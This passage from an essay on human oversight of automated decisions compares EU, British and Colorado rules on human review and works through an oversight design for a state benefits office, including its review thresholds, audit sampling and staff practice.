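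Neither article specifies when oversight ends. The European Commission can take a use off the high-risk list if it no longer poses significant risks, but that would exempt good and bad systems alike. The duties haven't begun. For listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, they were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. Until then, Bauer expects contracts, if anything, to determine whether a company's human fallback is real.

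### Britain's rules on automated decisions

Britain inherited the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions and has since loosened them. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on these decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can generally let software alone make a significant decision about someone. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

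The human here is whoever responds to an objection. These safeguards mainly serve the affected person's claim to a hearing. They catch an error only if someone contests it, so they would have been little help to the Michigan claimants who never read the program's questionnaires. They also don't give the public any say over the system's goals. The right to human intervention has no end date, and it doesn't weaken as the system becomes more accurate.

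The safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". An organisation can therefore avoid them by adding a reviewer whose involvement counts as meaningful. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in a report of 14 September 2026 that the mere presence of a person "is not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention". The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

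The committee's test is a good argument for having reviewers decide first. It is less useful for settling who should answer for the decision, because a reviewer could pass it while a manager takes the credit or avoids the blame.

The committee's other recommendations would serve reasons that the February rules leave out. It called for a risk-based AI Bill, prior approval of high-risk systems and an independent statutory oversight body. It also wanted to require developers to submit powerful models for evaluation and to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, which would help detect misalignment. Prior approval could give the public more control, depending on whether the approving body answers to Parliament. None of this is law, and *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that the government's deadline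 to respond has passed without any commitments.

### Colorado's burden of proof

Colorado has gone further than Britain in asking for evidence of human review. Its attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 for a law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains what they mean for hiring. If an AI scores, ranks or recommends a candidate and the employer looks at the result before or while deciding, the state presumes that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this by showing that the person who decided:

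- independently reviewed substantial information besides the AI's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so; and
- had the authority and expertise to reach their own view.

A hiring manager who interviews every candidate, reads their work samples and also sees their scores can probably rebut the presumption if there is evidence of the review, but a manager who hires the top name on the AI's list without looking at anything else can't.

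An earlier version of the rules might have protected independence better. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for comments on two proposed tests. One listed, as evidence against the presumption, a judgement the decision-maker had recorded before the AI's output was available. The other focused on what else the person reviewed, and the evidence Staney quotes from the adopted rules is closer to this second test. A manager who sees a low score and then reads the whole file looking for reasons to agree with it could perhaps satisfy this test.

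The adopted rules also count an employer's decision that was inconsistent with the AI's output as evidence of real review. That makes sense for a single case, but it gives employers a reason to occasionally overrule good recommendations. A better sign of real review is whether overrides improve decisions.

An employer who rebuts the presumption is exempt from the law's main duties for that decision, including the duties to explain the AI's role to a rejected candidate and to let the candidate request human review. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a similar exemption in California, whose rules don't apply if a person understands the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and can change the decision. Careful review at the start therefore replaces a later review by someone else. This is reasonable if the only aim is to keep software from deciding alone, but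 less reasonable if the aim is to catch errors, since the first reviewer can be wrong too.

Where the law does apply, a rejected candidate can ask for a second human decision, which the employer must complete within 45 days. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in the draft published in August, required this reviewer to be independent of the original decision-maker whenever feasible, and to be protected from retaliation and pressure by senior managers. The employer would have to record what original evidence the reviewer had, and what access they had to information about the AI's intended use, limitations, inputs and main factors. The draft covers staffing and information in much more detail than the EU or Britain does.

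Such a review could still fail, as one of the draft's examples shows. A shop's software refuses someone a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the shop's threshold, and no further review is necessary. A Michigan reviewer could likewise have confirmed that the program was averaging wages as designed. The draft did ask reviewers to look further if the request suggested that the system had considered the wrong factors, but a claimant would have had to know enough about the rule to complain about it.

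The adopted rules bar AI from assisting in the second review. The ban protects the reviewer's independence and suits people who want a human to hear them out. If the aim is accuracy, though, it could rule out a useful checker. The ban may also be hard to enforce. McClune cites a report that contractors whom OpenAI paid to grade its AI's answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

Colorado's rules don't require anyone to study the system as a whole. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new Act dropped the risk-management programmes and impact assessments that the Act it replaced had required. A hundred reviewers could each correct one unfair rejection without anyone noticing that all hundred candidates had gone to the same two colleges.

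The right to review has no sunset condition either, but it is limited. The law firm Venable explains in *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) that employers must offer review only where it is "commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, a company had to prove with specific evidence that review was unreasonable. The relevant factors included cost, the harm to the person and the availability of qualified reviewers, but not a low average error rate.

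It isn't clear when anyone will enforce the rules. A federal court suspended enforcement of the earlier Act in April after a challenge by the AI company xAI (National Law Review), and Staney reports that enforcement remains on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for more time on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, at least twelve months after the final rules, and complained that the state hadn't published an estimate of compliance costs.

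### One accountable reviewer or separate functions

Cost is one reason to give the whole job to one person. A lender with ten employees can't afford a review team, an auditor and a training officer. A single reviewer is also easier for everyone else to deal with, because refused applicants and regulators know whom to contact.

Dividing the work also creates gaps, which people who favour separate functions tend to underestimate. Each office can assume that another has dealt with a problem, and information gets lost between them. Michigan's investigators saw claimants' files, while officials elsewhere set the policy on averaging wages. Someone who handled the complaints and could change the policy might have connected the two much sooner.

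Still, one person can't do all five jobs. Nobody can audit their own decisions independently, and an employee can't stand in for the voters who are supposed to control the agency. Few people can both assess a benefit claim and investigate a model's aims. A single reviewer's blind spots would also affect all five jobs.

Combining the jobs also causes trouble when the AI improves. Suppose a lender employs one reviewer for every purpose and justifies the salary by the errors the reviewer catches. Once errors become rare, the lender will want to cut the post. But the same reviewer also answers for refusals and is the last employee who can assess a loan without the AI, so the lender would lose both functions without having decided that it no longer needs them.

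It makes sense to combine jobs that don't conflict. Checking cases and preserving skill go together well, and so do deciding a case and answering for it. The audit should stay separate from both pairs, and public control has to come from outside the organization. A small company can employ one reviewer to decide cases and answer for them, and buy an audit from an outside firm, while the law and the regulator supply public control. Gaps between offices remain, so the people doing each job also need a duty to tell the others what they find.

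### A design for the benefits office

Imagine a state benefits office that receives 10,000 claims a month. Its AI settles 8,000 routine claims and gets 0.5 percent of them wrong. Another 1,500 involve unusual wages or work histories, and it gets 5 percent of those wrong. In the remaining 500 it accuses the claimant of fraud, and 15 percent of the accusations are mistaken. The office could divide oversight like this:

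| Function | Who does it | What they see | What they may drop as accuracy improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case review | Experienced caseworkers | The claimant's file, then the AI's answer | Review of each type of claim that falls below break-even |
| System audit | An outside team, perhaps shared with other states | Logs, software versions, the supplier's test and training records, a random sample of claims | Some sampling of stable, low-risk claims, but not checks on the system's aims and access |
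| Responsible officer | A named senior official | Audit findings, complaints, appeals, all rule changes | Nothing, unless the law makes someone else answer |
| Public body | A legislative committee with a lay panel, and a separate appeals tribunal | Error rates by group, costs, the contract, fraud signals in confidence | Human approval of routine decisions, by a public vote |
| Practice programme | Everyone who might take over, and trainees | Closed claims without the AI's answer, then the known outcome | Practice of skills that nobody needs any more |

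Suppose the caseworkers catch 60 percent of the AI's errors and wrongly overturn 2 percent of its correct answers. Their review then reduces errors only where the AI is wrong more than about 3.2 percent of the time. Reviewing the routine claims would raise the number of errors there from 40 a month to about 175, and the office would have to hire about 22 more people. The caseworkers should review only the other 2,000 claims. At 20 minutes for an unusual claim and 40 for an accusation, that takes about 830 hours a month, or seven people, allowing for leave and practice.

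Review would cut the number of innocent people accused of fraud from 75 a month to 30, which is still a lot. The public body might reasonably forbid the office to use the program for accusations until the program improves, or require a caseworker to phone every claimant first. That decision depends on how much harm is acceptable, so the officer shouldn't make it alone. The caseworker who approves an accusation should sign the letter, and the officer answers for everything else.

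The auditors check 300 random routine claims a month. At the expected error rate, they would find one or two mistakes. They would find five or more by chance in only about 2 percent of months, so the office could restore human review whenever that happens. If an update raised the error rate to 3 percent, the auditors would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least five mistakes in the first month.

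If the program only recommends decisions, the auditors can guard against misalignment mostly by confirming that nobody has given it further access. If it can write to claimants and change payments, they need to read its logs and test it in situations where breaking a rule would help it finish a task. They need the power to suspend it, and they should send their reports to the public body and the officer at the same time, so that neither has to learn of problems from the other.

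Appeals also need to reach the people who can change the rules. If the tribunal finds a rule unlawful, the officer should have to suspend it within days and recheck the case of everyone it affected.

The practice programme has to include staff outside the review team. Fraud accusations can wait until an outage ends, but the other 9,500 claims come to about 450 each working day. Processing them at 20 minutes each takes about 22 people, and the office has seven reviewers. It could train 15 staff from other departments, or arrange to pay provisional benefits until the system returns. The second option is cheaper for a short outage, but it leaves a backlog to clear.

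Now suppose the AI improves, and its error rate falls to 2 percent for both unusual claims and accusations. Reviewing the unusual claims would then add errors, so the office can stop and save 500 hours a month. It should probably keep reviewing accusations. If accusing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a cheat go, reviewing accusations breaks even at an AI error rate of about 0.3 percent, well below the current 2 percent.

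The office would then need only about three reviewers, so 19 of the 22 people it would call on in an outage would get no regular practice in their ordinary work. Giving all 22 four hours of practice a month would take 88 hours, much less than the office has saved. It should budget for this practice when it ends the review, because a manager looking for further savings will find it hard to see what the practice produces.
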